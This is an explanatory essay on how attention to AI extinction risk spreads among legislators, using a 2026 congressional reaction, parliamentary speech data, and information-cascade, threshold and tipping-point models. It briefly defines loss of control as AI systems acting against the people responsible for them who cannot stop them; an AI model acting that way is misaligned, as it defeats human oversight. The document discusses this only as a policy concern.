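# How attention to AI risk spreads among lawmakers and the public

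## What political attention is and why AI risk received little of it

Since 2023, researchers and technology executives have publicly warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control or kill everyone. For three years, few legislators responded. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and repeated the warning on the social network X. Within days, dozens of members of the US Congress called for action.

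Lawmakers had heard similar warnings before. According to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas recalled that week that Elon Musk had told him a year earlier, on Cruz's own podcast, that the odds of AI destroying humanity were 10 to 20 percent. Representative Ted Lieu of California, who had long pressed for AI regulation, called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for a bill he was already sponsoring. Yet the post drew a broader response than earlier statements by staff at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, including from lawmakers who seldom join debates on governing AI, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. The content of the warning therefore probably explains little of the difference. The speaker or the timing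 may have mattered, or lawmakers may have begun to react to one another.

### Attention, agenda and salience

Political attention is the time, speech and formal business that politicians give to an issue. A post on X and a committee hearing both count, though the hearing takes far more effort. The agenda is narrower and includes only the few issues a legislature is dealing with at a given time. Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others, as distinct from what they believe about it.

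AI in the autumn of 2026 shows how much belief, salience, attention and the agenda can differ. In a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). That result doesn't measure salience, since a person can hold this belief and still vote entirely on the price of health care. In Congress, attention was high in the second week of September, but the agenda hardly moved. The Axios reporter Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found no sign that the Republican leaders of the two chambers regarded the matter as pressing. The one AI-related bill that the Speaker of the House planned to bring to the floor concerned data centers, the buildings that house the computers on which AI runs. Members had a local reason to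 care about data centers, since seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of one in their area, according to a Gallup poll described that May (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

High salience does not produce law by itself either. In a 2026 Gallup poll, 61 percent of Americans worried "a great deal" about health care, more than about any other domestic issue, according to Semafor's *More worry a 'great deal' about health costs than economy, poll finds*. Yet lawmakers had failed to extend the enhanced insurance subsidies that expired the year before.

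### What "AI risk" covers

"AI risk" here means loss of control, catastrophic misuse and extinction. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop it. Catastrophic misuse is deliberate, as when someone uses AI to help make a biological weapon. Extinction is the worst outcome either could lead to. The term excludes job losses, biased decisions, faked images and the electricity use of data centers, though these are also political issues about AI.

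Much of the worry about losing control of AI concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent. According to International Business Times, he also stressed that current models pose relatively little risk and that he is concerned about future superintelligent systems that can improve themselves.

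Lawmakers who talk about AI risk do not all mean the same risks. Senator Amy Klobuchar was writing a bill, which Cruz hoped to advance, on nuclear and biological threats that AI might make easier, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. A member could vote for the bill and think the ban absurd, so any count of lawmakers "concerned about AI risk" groups together people who disagree with each other.

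AI risk had received some political attention before Coxon's resignation. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of the argument that capable AI agents would tend to seek power, even argues that political interest in existential risk has outgrown the arguments for it. Its examples include the international summit that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened in 2023 and SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor then vetoed. In July 2026, two months before the resignation, six members of the House from both parties proposed compulsory security audits for the most powerful models. But the attention lacked breadth, in that few members with no record on the subject were willing to speak about it.

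### Why attention is scarce

Legislatures have little time. When Coxon's posts appeared, the House had four days left in session before the November election, by Solender's count. Committee time is short too. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counted 102 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2025, across both chambers and every AI subject from health to defense. Since 2017, the most witnesses have testified on general AI governance (113) and national security and defense (74). The report has no separate category for catastrophic risk, though some testimony about it presumably falls under those two.

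One ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on a committee, told Solender that it "would be a waste" to have aides learn about AI in depth when a special committee could do that work. This is sensible for a single office, but if most offices reason the same way, very few people in Congress can judge a warning about AI on its merits.

Every new issue also competes with others for attention. In Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), 74 percent of American adults in April 2026 called the role of money in politics a "very big" problem, 73 percent said the same of the affordability of health care, 66 percent of inflation and 64 percent of the federal budget deficit. These rankings shift, partly with party politics. In May 2024, under a Democratic president, 80 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats called inflation a very big problem. By April 2026, under a Republican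 president, 55 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats did. A lawmaker who takes up a new subject has to set aside one of these problems for a while, and voters already feel most of them.

AI risk was also at a disadvantage because it didn't fit any party's existing story. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, draw on earlier research to argue that parties often avoid technological issues when it is unclear which party "owns" them, and that when parties do engage, they use the political vocabularies they already have. Lost jobs fit the vocabulary of left-wing parties and national competitiveness fits that of right-wing parties, but extinction doesn't fit either particularly well. The point about extinction is an inference from their argument, but it is consistent with what parliaments discussed.

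### How much legislatures talked about AI

The best baseline comes from the same study, for which Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Japan and Brazil. The speeches were given in plenary debates of the lower or only chamber between January 2023 and April 2026, and procedural remarks were left out. They searched the speeches, in their original languages, for terms for AI, automation and related technologies, and found 19,411 that matched. The matches rose from 1.06 percent of all substantive speeches in 2023 to 1.70 percent, or roughly one in sixty, in the first four months of 2026, an increase of 60 percent.

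The search was deliberately broad because the researchers planned to remove false matches later, so the percentages include some speeches about automation that have little to do with AI as most people now use the word. The percentages also cover all speech about AI, and only part of that is about catastrophic risk. The researchers did not measure that part because they were interested in work.

Their coding does allow a rough bound on the growth in speech about AI escaping control. They used a large language model to classify each matching speech by whether it connected the technology to jobs, skills or working conditions. The model matched the human coding on 97.8 percent of a set of 538 speeches. The work-related share of AI speech rose from 18.0 percent in 2023 to 33.8 percent in 2026. As a share of all speeches, AI speech about work therefore rose from about 0.19 to 0.57 percent, and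 all other AI speech from about 0.87 to 1.13 percent, so about 60 percent of the growth was speech about work. Speech about AI escaping control would mostly fall in the remainder, which grew more slowly and also includes defense, deepfakes, schools, policing and other topics.

Speakers also showed little alarm in the debate about work. Investment and support for adoption made up 55.2 percent of the responses they proposed, and regulation or restriction made up 21.8 percent. Even within regulation, the largest topic was copyright and the protection of creative industries and the media.

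Stanford HAI's newest count of AI mentions in legislatures, in its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), covers 75 countries and territories. It found 1,889 mentions in 2024, up 21.3 percent from 1,557 in 2023 and more than nine times the 2016 figure. Spain alone accounted for 314 of the 2024 total. The method is crude because it counts legislative sessions in which the phrase "artificial intelligence" occurs at least once, so a passing reference counts as much as a day-long debate. The 2026 edition instead measures attention in the US Congress by the number of hearing witnesses. There the jump came early, from 18 witnesses in 2022 to 131 in 2023, and the number was 102 in 2025.

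This kind of growth began before the warnings. Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) already described the Congress of 2019–2020 as the most AI-focused in history, with more than three times as many mentions of AI in the Congressional Record as the previous Congress. Little of the talk became law; members of Congress proposed 221 AI-related bills in 2024, and four passed. Almost any member can introduce a bill, but getting it onto the agenda depends on people with other priorities.

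### Cascade, common reaction or recruitment

A cascade is a chain in which each person's visible act makes the next person more likely to do the same. Economists and sociologists have built formal models of cascades, in some of which people copy others' judgement and in others wait until enough people have spoken. A sudden rise in the number of lawmakers talking about AI risk could be a cascade, but it could also be a common reaction, in which many people respond independently to one event, or recruitment, in which an organised campaign wins them over one at a time.

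Some invented numbers show why a chart cannot settle it. Suppose 40 lawmakers speak up.

- **Common reaction:** 400 lawmakers see the same news and each has a 10 percent chance of responding, whatever the others do. On average 40 respond.
- **Cascade:** only four respond to the news, but each statement prompts 0.9 further statements on average. The total is 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on, which comes to 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40.
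- **Recruitment:** a campaigner meets 80 lawmakers and persuades half of them.

If one of the first people to speak had kept quiet, the common reaction and the recruitment drive would each have lost one statement. The cascade would have lost ten on average, because the chain that began with that person would never have started. Forty independent reactions also represent forty separate judgements that the news deserved a response, while forty statements in the cascade may reflect little more than four such judgements.

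Real episodes leave several kinds of trace by which to tell the processes apart:

| Evidence | Common reaction | Cascade | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Fastest just after the event, then falling | Slow at first, faster as more people act | Follows the campaign's calendar |
| Who acts next | Those who saw the event early or already cared | Colleagues and allies of those who have just acted | Those whom the campaign has just met |
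| Reasons and wording | Refer to the event | Refer to colleagues or echo them | Echo the campaign's briefing |
| If the first few had stayed silent | Little change | Far fewer statements | Little change while the campaign goes on |

Pace is the weakest of these kinds of evidence. People hear news at different times, so even independent reactions can start slowly and speed up, and a cascade that ends within two days looks like a single burst. Stated reasons are better but biased, because politicians would rather cite a researcher's warning than admit to following a colleague. The order in which people act is more useful when statements carry exact times and there is a record of who works with whom. The best evidence of recruitment is the campaign's own list of meetings, provided that it includes the lawmakers who said no.

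The last row comes closest to the definition of a cascade, but nobody can observe it directly. As the nearest substitute, researchers can compare similar warnings that early speakers did and did not take up, or lawmakers who saw the same news but had different numbers of colleagues already speaking. Mixtures are also likely. For example, an event can prompt ten people to speak, and those ten can prompt thirty more, or a campaign can recruit a few people whose example brings in others it never contacted. Researchers therefore need to estimate how many of the later speakers in any actual episode would have spoken anyway.

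## Copying the judgement of others: the information cascade model

Some lawmakers may speak about AI risk only because colleagues already have. Such copying can be reasonable, because agreement among several people who may have looked into a subject is evidence for their view. An information cascade begins when that evidence seems so strong that a person would make the same choice regardless of their own information.

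Economists set out the idea in two papers published the same year. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, wanted to explain why mass behaviour spreads and collapses so fast. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, showed that people who each choose sensibly can end up copying others instead of using their own information, and that the result is inefficient.

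### How a cascade starts

In the simplest version of the model, a claim is initially equally likely to be true or false. Legislators decide one after another, in a fixed order, whether to endorse it, and each wants only to be right. Before choosing, each receives one private piece of evidence, called a signal, which points to the correct answer with probability p. The value of p is the same for everyone and lies between one half (a useless signal) and one (a perfect signal). The signals err independently. Legislators can see all earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

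Suppose that p is 0.6.

- **Ada** goes first. She has only her own signal, so she follows it, and everyone can work out from her choice what the signal was. Say she endorses the claim.
- **Ben** infers that Ada's signal was favourable. If his is favourable too, he endorses. If his is unfavourable, the two signals cancel, he is back at even odds, and he tosses a coin.
- **Cora** sees two endorsements. She knows that Ada's signal was favourable and that Ben's probably was, though he may have had an unfavourable one and tossed the coin. If the claim is true, the chance of two endorsements is 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) = 0.48. If it is false, the chance is 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) = 0.28. The odds are therefore 48 to 28 in favour of the claim, a probability of 63 percent. An unfavourable signal of her own would only lower this to 53 percent, so she endorses the claim whatever her signal.

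Dev, who comes fourth, knows that Cora would have endorsed the claim whichever signal she received. He learns nothing from her choice, so he faces the same problem she did and endorses the claim too. Everyone after him does the same. If Ada and Ben had both rejected the claim, a cascade of rejection would have started in the same way. If they had disagreed, their signals would have cancelled out and Cora would have been in Ada's position. A cascade starts as soon as one choice has been made two more times than the other.

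In Banerjee's version, the options lie on a continuous scale, only an exactly correct choice is rewarded, and some people have no signal. Those who have one can't tell whether it is exactly right or pure noise. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), explains that people repeat an earlier choice exactly, instead of moving it a little towards their own evidence, because a near miss earns nothing.

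### How often a cascade is wrong

Suppose that the claim is true. The first two legislators start a correct cascade with probability p(1 + p)/2, which is 0.48 in the example. They start a wrong one with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, or 0.28. With probability p(1 − p), or 0.24, they disagree and the next two begin afresh. Because a disagreement only restarts the process, the chance that the eventual cascade is correct is 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.28). In general it is

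p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

With p = 0.6, about 63 percent of cascades are right, barely better than the 60 percent for one person judging alone, and about 37 percent are wrong. The figures are the same if the claim is false. Cascades also start early. The chance that none has begun after ten people is 0.24 to the fifth power, or less than 0.1 percent.

The group has the evidence to do much better but never uses it. The table compares a cascade with a group of 11 people who each follow their own signal, without seeing anyone else's choice, and then adopt the majority's choice.

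| One person alone is right | The eventual cascade is right | A majority of 11 independent judgements is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 63% |
| 60% | 63% | 75% |
| 70% | 75% | 92% |
| 80% | 86% | 99% |

If each person's own judgement is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a secret ballot of three people would be right 65 percent of the time, more often than a cascade of thousands of people.

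The order in which people choose can matter more than the evidence they hold between them. If the first two signals are favourable and the next two unfavourable, everyone endorses the claim, but if the same four signals arrive in the opposite order, everyone rejects it. A better-informed first speaker can also make the group less accurate. Suppose Ada's signal is known to be right 61 percent of the time and everyone else's 60 percent. Ben and everyone after him now copy her even when their own signals disagree, so the group is right 61 percent of the time instead of 63. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in the survey that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some courts, including those of the US Navy, still do something similar. In congressional hearings, by contrast, the chair and the ranking member usually speak first.

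### Why a small disclosure can reverse a cascade

A cascade of a thousand endorsements rests on no more evidence than a cascade of three. People in a cascade remain close to indifferent between following the others and not, however many have joined, so it does not become harder to break as it grows. In their original paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity that comes from punishment or a wish to fit in, which does become harder to break as more people conform.

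In the example, a public report only slightly more reliable than chance can break the cascade. Everyone in the cascade puts the probability of the claim at 63 percent before considering their own signal. Suppose a public report then comes out against the claim. If such reports are right more than about 53 percent of the time, a legislator with an unfavourable signal will now reject the claim, and private evidence begins to count again. If they are right more than 72 percent of the time, even legislators with favourable signals will reject it, and the cascade reverses immediately.

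Occasional public disclosures therefore make cascades much more likely to be correct. For signals that are right 75 percent of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that 81 percent of cascades would be correct by the thousandth person without public information. The figure rose to 86 percent with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and to 98 percent with an average of ten.

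They also describe a possible real case, from a New Mexico village with 84 corn growers. The share planting a new hybrid rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, because the hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3 percent, because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse. The villagers could test their choice by tasting the corn, but a legislature that has wrongly accepted or dismissed a warning of human extinction has no such direct test. It has only indirect evidence from research and from accidents with existing AI systems.

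### Laboratory tests

Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the model on students in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. They picked one of two urns at random and didn't tell the students which. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held two marked "b" and one marked "a", so a single ball indicated the correct urn two times in three. Each student saw one ball in private, then guessed the urn aloud so the others could hear, and received cash for a correct guess. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses favoured one urn strongly enough that a student was more likely to be right by ignoring their own ball.

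That is strong evidence that people can reason as the model requires, at least when the problem is simple and they know exactly how good everyone's information is. But matching guesses don't prove that anyone ignored their own evidence, because a participant whose ball agrees with the earlier guesses would have guessed the same anyway. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, therefore recorded participants' beliefs as well as their choices, and used a model that allowed for mistakes by earlier participants. Anyone who suspects such mistakes has reason to give earlier choices less weight.

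Experience may help people judge how much they can learn from others' choices. In *Information Cascades*, Alevy, Haigh and List ran a similar experiment with professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade. The professionals judged the quality of public information better than students did, but they too sometimes copied others' wrong choices.

The most important qualification comes from the economist Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 review of 13 such experiments. When the evidence favoured following others, participants usually stuck with their own signal. On average they gave it up only when the odds against it were worse than two to one, whereas the model assumes they would do so at anything worse than even odds. Individuals therefore choose wrongly more often, but the group benefits because their choices reveal more private evidence. If everyone in the example were known to follow the two-to-one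 rule, a cascade would need a lead of three choices and would be right about 77 percent of the time.

### What a tenth signature adds

Most legislators know less about AI risk than Ada knew about her claim, because they have no signal unless they spend time getting one. In the survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that the outcome changes if investigating takes even a little effort. Ben would endorse the claim if his own research agreed with Ada's choice and would be indifferent if it disagreed, so he loses nothing by copying her. He therefore doesn't do the research, and neither does anyone after him, which makes the group right exactly as often as Ada. The ranking member who saw no point in having aides study AI in depth was reasoning much as Ben does.

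Counting experts does not free legislators from this problem, because experts also share sources. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and their estimates are equally reliable. If they have all read the same few scientists, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, the ten estimates are worth only 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 1.82, independent estimates. Nine would be worth 1.80, so the tenth adds only about 2 percent of an independent estimate. At this correlation, no number of experts would be worth more than two independent estimates.

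Shared evidence can still be good evidence. If the few scientists are right, everyone who relies on them is right too, and a long list of signatures at least shows that many people found the scientists credible. A tenth signatory adds much more if they checked the argument independently and would have refused to sign if they had found it flawed. Readers of an open letter usually can't tell which signatories meet both conditions.

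People also tend to treat each earlier choice as if it came from separate evidence. The survey describes models of this mistake, known as correlation neglect. Someone who saw ten endorsements and took each for an independent signal with 60 percent accuracy would put the probability that the claim is true at 98 percent. If the ten formed a cascade, the correct figure would be 63 percent. The error also undermines the prediction that cascades are fragile, because people who make it grow more confident as the cascade grows, and a modest disclosure will no longer change their minds.

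A statement against the speaker's own interest is stronger evidence because the speaker would be unlikely to make it if it were false. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a speaker who profits from a claim would make it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false. Hearing it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, so a listener who thought it 10 percent likely would now think it about 14 percent likely. A speaker who stands to lose by the claim might make it only 30 percent of the time if it were true and 5 percent if it were false. Hearing it from that speaker multiplies the odds by 6, which would move the same listener from 10 percent to 40 percent.

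It is hard to tell where a speaker's interest lies when the subject is AI. An executive who warns that AI could kill everyone may invite regulation, but may also advertise the power of the company's products or favour rules that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. Employees' interests are clearer, since they risk their jobs. Hubinger, for instance, had little obvious to gain by backing Coxon. But speaking out at personal risk is mainly evidence of sincerity, and sincere people can be wrong. Coxon and Hubinger had also worked at the same company and presumably drew on much of the same research, so their warnings should count for less than two independent ones.

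### How well the model fits a legislature

In the basic model, people act in a fixed order, but lawmakers choose when to speak. When people can wait, those with poor information gain the most from seeing what others do. The survey describes a model in which everyone waits until the best-informed person acts, and then the rest follow immediately. An observer would see a long silence and then a rush, much as in Congress before and after Coxon's resignation, and the entire rush would rest on one person's evidence. However, the pattern would look the same if lawmakers were all reacting to the same dramatic news, and they also have reasons to wait that are unrelated to information, such as fear of ridicule.

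People can also change their minds. In a model where firms keep receiving information and can drop a project after starting it, they eventually make the right choice, sometimes after many of them quit at about the same time. Lawmakers can also reverse a position, but less freely, because they may look inconsistent when they do.

Lawmakers also talk to each other, but sharing only part of what they know may not prevent a wrong cascade. If everyone could learn all the earlier signals, a large group would almost certainly reach the right answer. However, Bikhchandani and colleagues report that wrong cascades can last forever when each person learns the private signal of the one just before them, or when people can ask about a predecessor's reasoning with a little time or effort. This is a reason to prefer a hearing, in which scientists present their evidence and answer questions, to a letter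 that lists only their names.

Lawmakers also have more options than yes or no, ranging from a post on X through a bill on testing to a ban on superintelligence. In the survey's calculations, more options often let people reveal more of what they think, but when signals are weak, a middle option can hide them completely. Suppose that people can choose 0, ½ or 1, that the truth is either 0 or 1, and that the penalty is the square of the error. If a signal is right 70 percent of the time, following it brings an average penalty of 0.30, while choosing ½ brings a penalty of 0.25. The first person therefore picks ½ whatever their signal, which reveals nothing to later people, so they do the same. A statement that AI "raises serious questions" is a similar middle option, and dozens of them would reveal almost nothing about what the speakers believe.

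The model's worst mismatch with lawmakers is that they gain or lose by the positions they take, whereas people in the model care only about being right. If agreeing with others brings even a small benefit, Ben strictly prefers to copy Ada, and the whole group follows her. If crowding is a disadvantage, as when the fiftieth lawmaker to speak gets no credit or press coverage, people have a reason not to follow. In some models that include this disadvantage, people never settle on a single choice. Lawmakers who copy for the sake of party or career are not in an information cascade, and new evidence may not move them. One test is whether support changes after a credible disclosure that contradicts the popular position. If it barely changes, people were probably not copying for information, unless they had counted every endorsement as separate evidence.

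Insofar as lawmakers copy one another for information, the number who have spoken is a poor guide to whether AI is dangerous. In the example, the probability that the claim is true is 63 percent after either two endorsements or two hundred. If a sceptic shows that most of the two hundred were copying, their support is still weak evidence for the claim, worth about as much as two endorsements. The strength of the scientific case also does not depend on what the lawmakers did.

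The same holds for silence. A lawmaker in 2025 who knew that researchers had been giving warnings for two years, and who saw few colleagues respond, might have inferred that the others had looked into the warnings and found nothing in them, though most had probably not looked. The survey also describes cases where people see only those who act. People who know they come late then take the small number to mean that many before them considered acting and decided against it. Three years of quiet in Congress may therefore have provided no more evidence about AI than the rush that ended it.

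## Waiting for others to speak first: thresholds, silence and common knowledge

A lawmaker who already believes the warnings about AI may still say nothing, because the first person to mention human extinction in a chamber risks ridicule. That risk has probably gone by the time the fiftieth person speaks. The number of colleagues who have spoken matters to this lawmaker because it makes speaking safer, whether or not it is evidence about AI.

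Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, described decisions of this kind by giving each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. His main example was a riot, but he thought the idea also applied to strikes, voting and leaving a boring lecture.

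### Two nearly identical chambers

Imagine a chamber of 100 lawmakers whose thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The lawmaker with threshold 0 speaks about AI risk whatever the others do. One speaker is enough for the lawmaker with threshold 1 to speak, two are enough for the next, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

If a lawmaker with a threshold of 2 replaces the one with a threshold of 1, the first lawmaker still speaks, but nobody else is willing to be second, so the chain stops there. A reporter would probably describe the original chamber as alarmed about AI and the new one as indifferent, apart from one outlier. Yet 99 of the 100 members are the same, and the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

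Granovetter's general rule uses F(x), the share of members whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r has spoken, the share at the next step is F(r), and the chain stops when F(r) = r. The result depends on the whole distribution of thresholds, so the average can be a very bad guide to it. For example, in a bell-shaped distribution with an average threshold of 25, the chain stops at about four speakers if about two-thirds of the thresholds lie between 13 and 37, but nearly everyone speaks if two-thirds lie between 12 and 38. No realistic survey of lawmakers could detect such a small difference in spread.

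Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Granovetter imagined a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 percent is equally common and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37 percent of the crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody acts. In roughly another 14 percent, one person acts but nobody is willing to be second. So about half of the crowds never get past one person, although they come from the same population as the crowds that riot. If elections fill legislatures in a similarly random way, one parliament could take up AI risk while another ignores it, even if their members hold similar views overall.

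People also give more weight to their friends than to strangers. Granovetter described someone with a threshold of 50 percent in a crowd where 48 of 100 have acted. If that person counts friends twice, and 15 of their 20 friends have acted, the share they perceive is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so they join. In his team's simulations, however, friendships disrupted complete cascades much more easily than they started new ones. When the team added friendships to the group in which everyone had acted, the most common result was that only one person acted. In the group where only one had acted, friendships rarely raised the number above five or ten.

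Silence is therefore poor evidence of indifference. Speaking up doesn't reliably show concern either, because a threshold describes what people will do, which may differ from what they think is right. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't think it right to break the law or particularly want to. They joined in because they would have lost status by refusing. A lawmaker might likewise issue a statement on AI because colleagues have done so and silence has begun to look negligent.

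The model explains little when most thresholds are either 0 or 100 percent, because hardly anyone is then waiting for others to speak. A burst of speech would then be many people reacting separately to the same event, like people on a street opening umbrellas when it starts to rain, an example Granovetter borrowed from the sociologist Max Weber.

### Why such shifts surprise the participants

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, asked why some revolutions surprise even their leaders. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, directing the opposition from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive. Even in December 1978, Khomeini's aides expected his exile to continue and were seeking somewhere for him to live once he could no longer stay in France.

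Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, which means publicly misstating one's views because of social pressure. He defined a person's private preference as the position they would take in a secret ballot. In public, each person weighs their reputation against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. Their reputation improves as more people share the position they declare.

A simplified version of his model shows how a lawmaker's private view leads to a threshold for speaking out. Let x be how far a lawmaker privately favours acting on AI risk, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and let S be the share of colleagues who have publicly called for action. Calling for action brings S in reputation and x in integrity. Siding with those who dismiss the risk brings 1 − S in reputation and 1 − x in integrity. The lawmaker calls for action once S + x is at least (1 − S) + (1 − x),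 which simplifies to S ≥ 1 − x. If reputation counts twice as much as integrity, the threshold becomes (3 − 2x)/4.

| Private support for action (x) | Threshold if reputation and integrity count equally | Threshold if reputation counts double |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 65% |

In the last column, even the most committed lawmaker waits for a quarter of the chamber to join, so nobody starts, however many members are privately alarmed. In the bottom row, a sceptic who cares a lot about reputation joins sooner once the movement is large, so the pressure that at first kept members from voicing concern will later keep them from voicing doubt.

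Cascades take people by surprise because nobody can see anyone else's threshold. In the second chamber of 100, if one member's threshold fell from 2 to 1, perhaps because of a convincing report, the number of speakers would rise from one to a hundred. Until the first lawmaker spoke, this member would behave exactly as before, so neither colleagues nor lobbyists would see any sign of the change. The member would not know how much depended on it either.

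Kuran later applied the idea to the collapse of communist rule in eastern Europe in 1989 and, in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), to India's caste system and affirmative action in the United States. In an interview with Persuasion, he added the Arab Spring, the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election. The breadth of this list is a reason for caution, because after almost any political surprise one can claim that people had been hiding their views, and the lack of earlier evidence will seem to fit. Kuran argued that historians overestimate what people could have known before a revolution, because later events make the trends look obvious.

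Kuran assumed that each person has a negligible effect on the outcome and so ignores that effect. But a committee chair who speaks about AI can sometimes get a hearing or a bill, so a concerned chair has a reason to speak that an ordinary Iranian didn't. Unlike the people in his model, lawmakers can also stay silent, which compromises their integrity less than lying does. Their silence misleads colleagues only if the colleagues read it as a lack of concern.

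### What a public event adds to private conversations

Private conversations help lawmakers learn one another's views, but can still leave them unwilling to speak publicly. Suppose three senators, Eve, Finn and Gita, all worry about AI, and each will speak only if both of the others do. Each pair has talked in private, so each senator knows that the other two are worried. But Eve doesn't know that Finn and Gita have talked. If they haven't, Finn doesn't know that Gita is worried, so he will stay silent, and Eve would be exposed if she spoke. Finn and Gita are in the same position, so all three stay silent.

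A dinner with all three at the table would solve the problem. Each would hear the others, see them hear each other, and know that they had all noticed this. Their concern would then be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that the others know, and so on. *Rational ritual* (Chwe, 2001) applies this idea to public ceremonies and other gatherings. According to Powell's synopsis of the book, people who want to take part only if others do must know what the others know, and the book's examples range from Super Bowl advertising to the circular layout of festivals in the French Revolution.

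Common knowledge can also close the gap in the second chamber of 100, where two members have a threshold of 2. If they learn this about each other and agree to speak together after the first lawmaker, each will have the two colleagues they need. The other 97 members then follow, starting with the one whose threshold is 3. A letter kept secret until enough people have signed it works the same way. The campaign group ControlAI has made creating common knowledge part of its strategy with UK lawmakers. Coxon's post may have had a similar effect in September 2026, since members of Congress could see colleagues respond to it.

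A public event can just as easily entrench silence. If a lawmaker warns about extinction at a crowded hearing and the others laugh, everyone present learns that speaking up invites ridicule, and that everyone else has learned it too. The same reaction to a private warning would do less damage.

### The experiment behind the 25 percent figure

Campaigners sometimes claim that a committed minority of about 25 percent can change a whole group. The figure comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), an experiment with 194 people recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people anonymously and at random, showed both the same picture of a face, and had each type a name for it. Partners earned ten cents each if the names matched and lost ten cents each if they didn't, according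 to the paper's supplement.

Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then had confederates, who looked like ordinary participants, push a different name in every round. Confederates made up between 15 and 35 percent of each group. In the five groups where they made up less than 25 percent, an average of only 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 percent or more, between 72 and 100 percent of the other participants used it. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the minority that failed.

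Ten groups is a small sample, but the result matches what the researchers had predicted from a simple model, in which people use whichever name they have met most often in their last 12 or so encounters. A rough calculation shows why this produces a tipping point. With 20 percent of the group committed to the new name, the chance that it is the more common one in someone's last 12 encounters is about 1 percent (if a coin toss settles ties), which yields too few converts to change much. With 30 percent committed, the chance is about 8 percent. Those converts also use the new name, which raises the chance for everyone else to about 16 percent, then 27 percent, and soon the whole group switches. The tipping point in this calculation is about 24 percent.

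That boundary depends on the assumptions. In the supplement's simulations, tipping took a minority of 40 percent when people remembered 100 encounters, but less than 10 percent when people liked the new name twice as much as the old one. Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25 percent to be universal. Other estimates vary even more. Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, put the range at 10 to 43 percent and found that tipping may not happen at all when people are resistant. According to *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), some observers of real societies have credited minorities as small as 0.3 percent with major changes in language and customs.

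A naming game also leaves out much of what matters in a legislature. The players didn't care which name won, so the confederates had only habit to overcome. Lawmakers have views, donors and voters, and some are as committed to rapid AI development as others are to restricting it. The players had to type something in every round, whereas a lawmaker can avoid the subject for years. The players were also anonymous, while everyone in Congress knows who is speaking and for which party.

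Party identity seems to matter even when the stakes are artificial. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues ran a similar coordination experiment around the 2020 US elections. Once each group had settled on a choice, the researchers changed the payoffs to give half its members a strong incentive to switch. The options had neutral labels in some groups and images associated with political parties in others. According to the researchers' summary, *Group identities make social tipping unreliable*, the partisan images made tipping unreliable even though the payoffs were the same.

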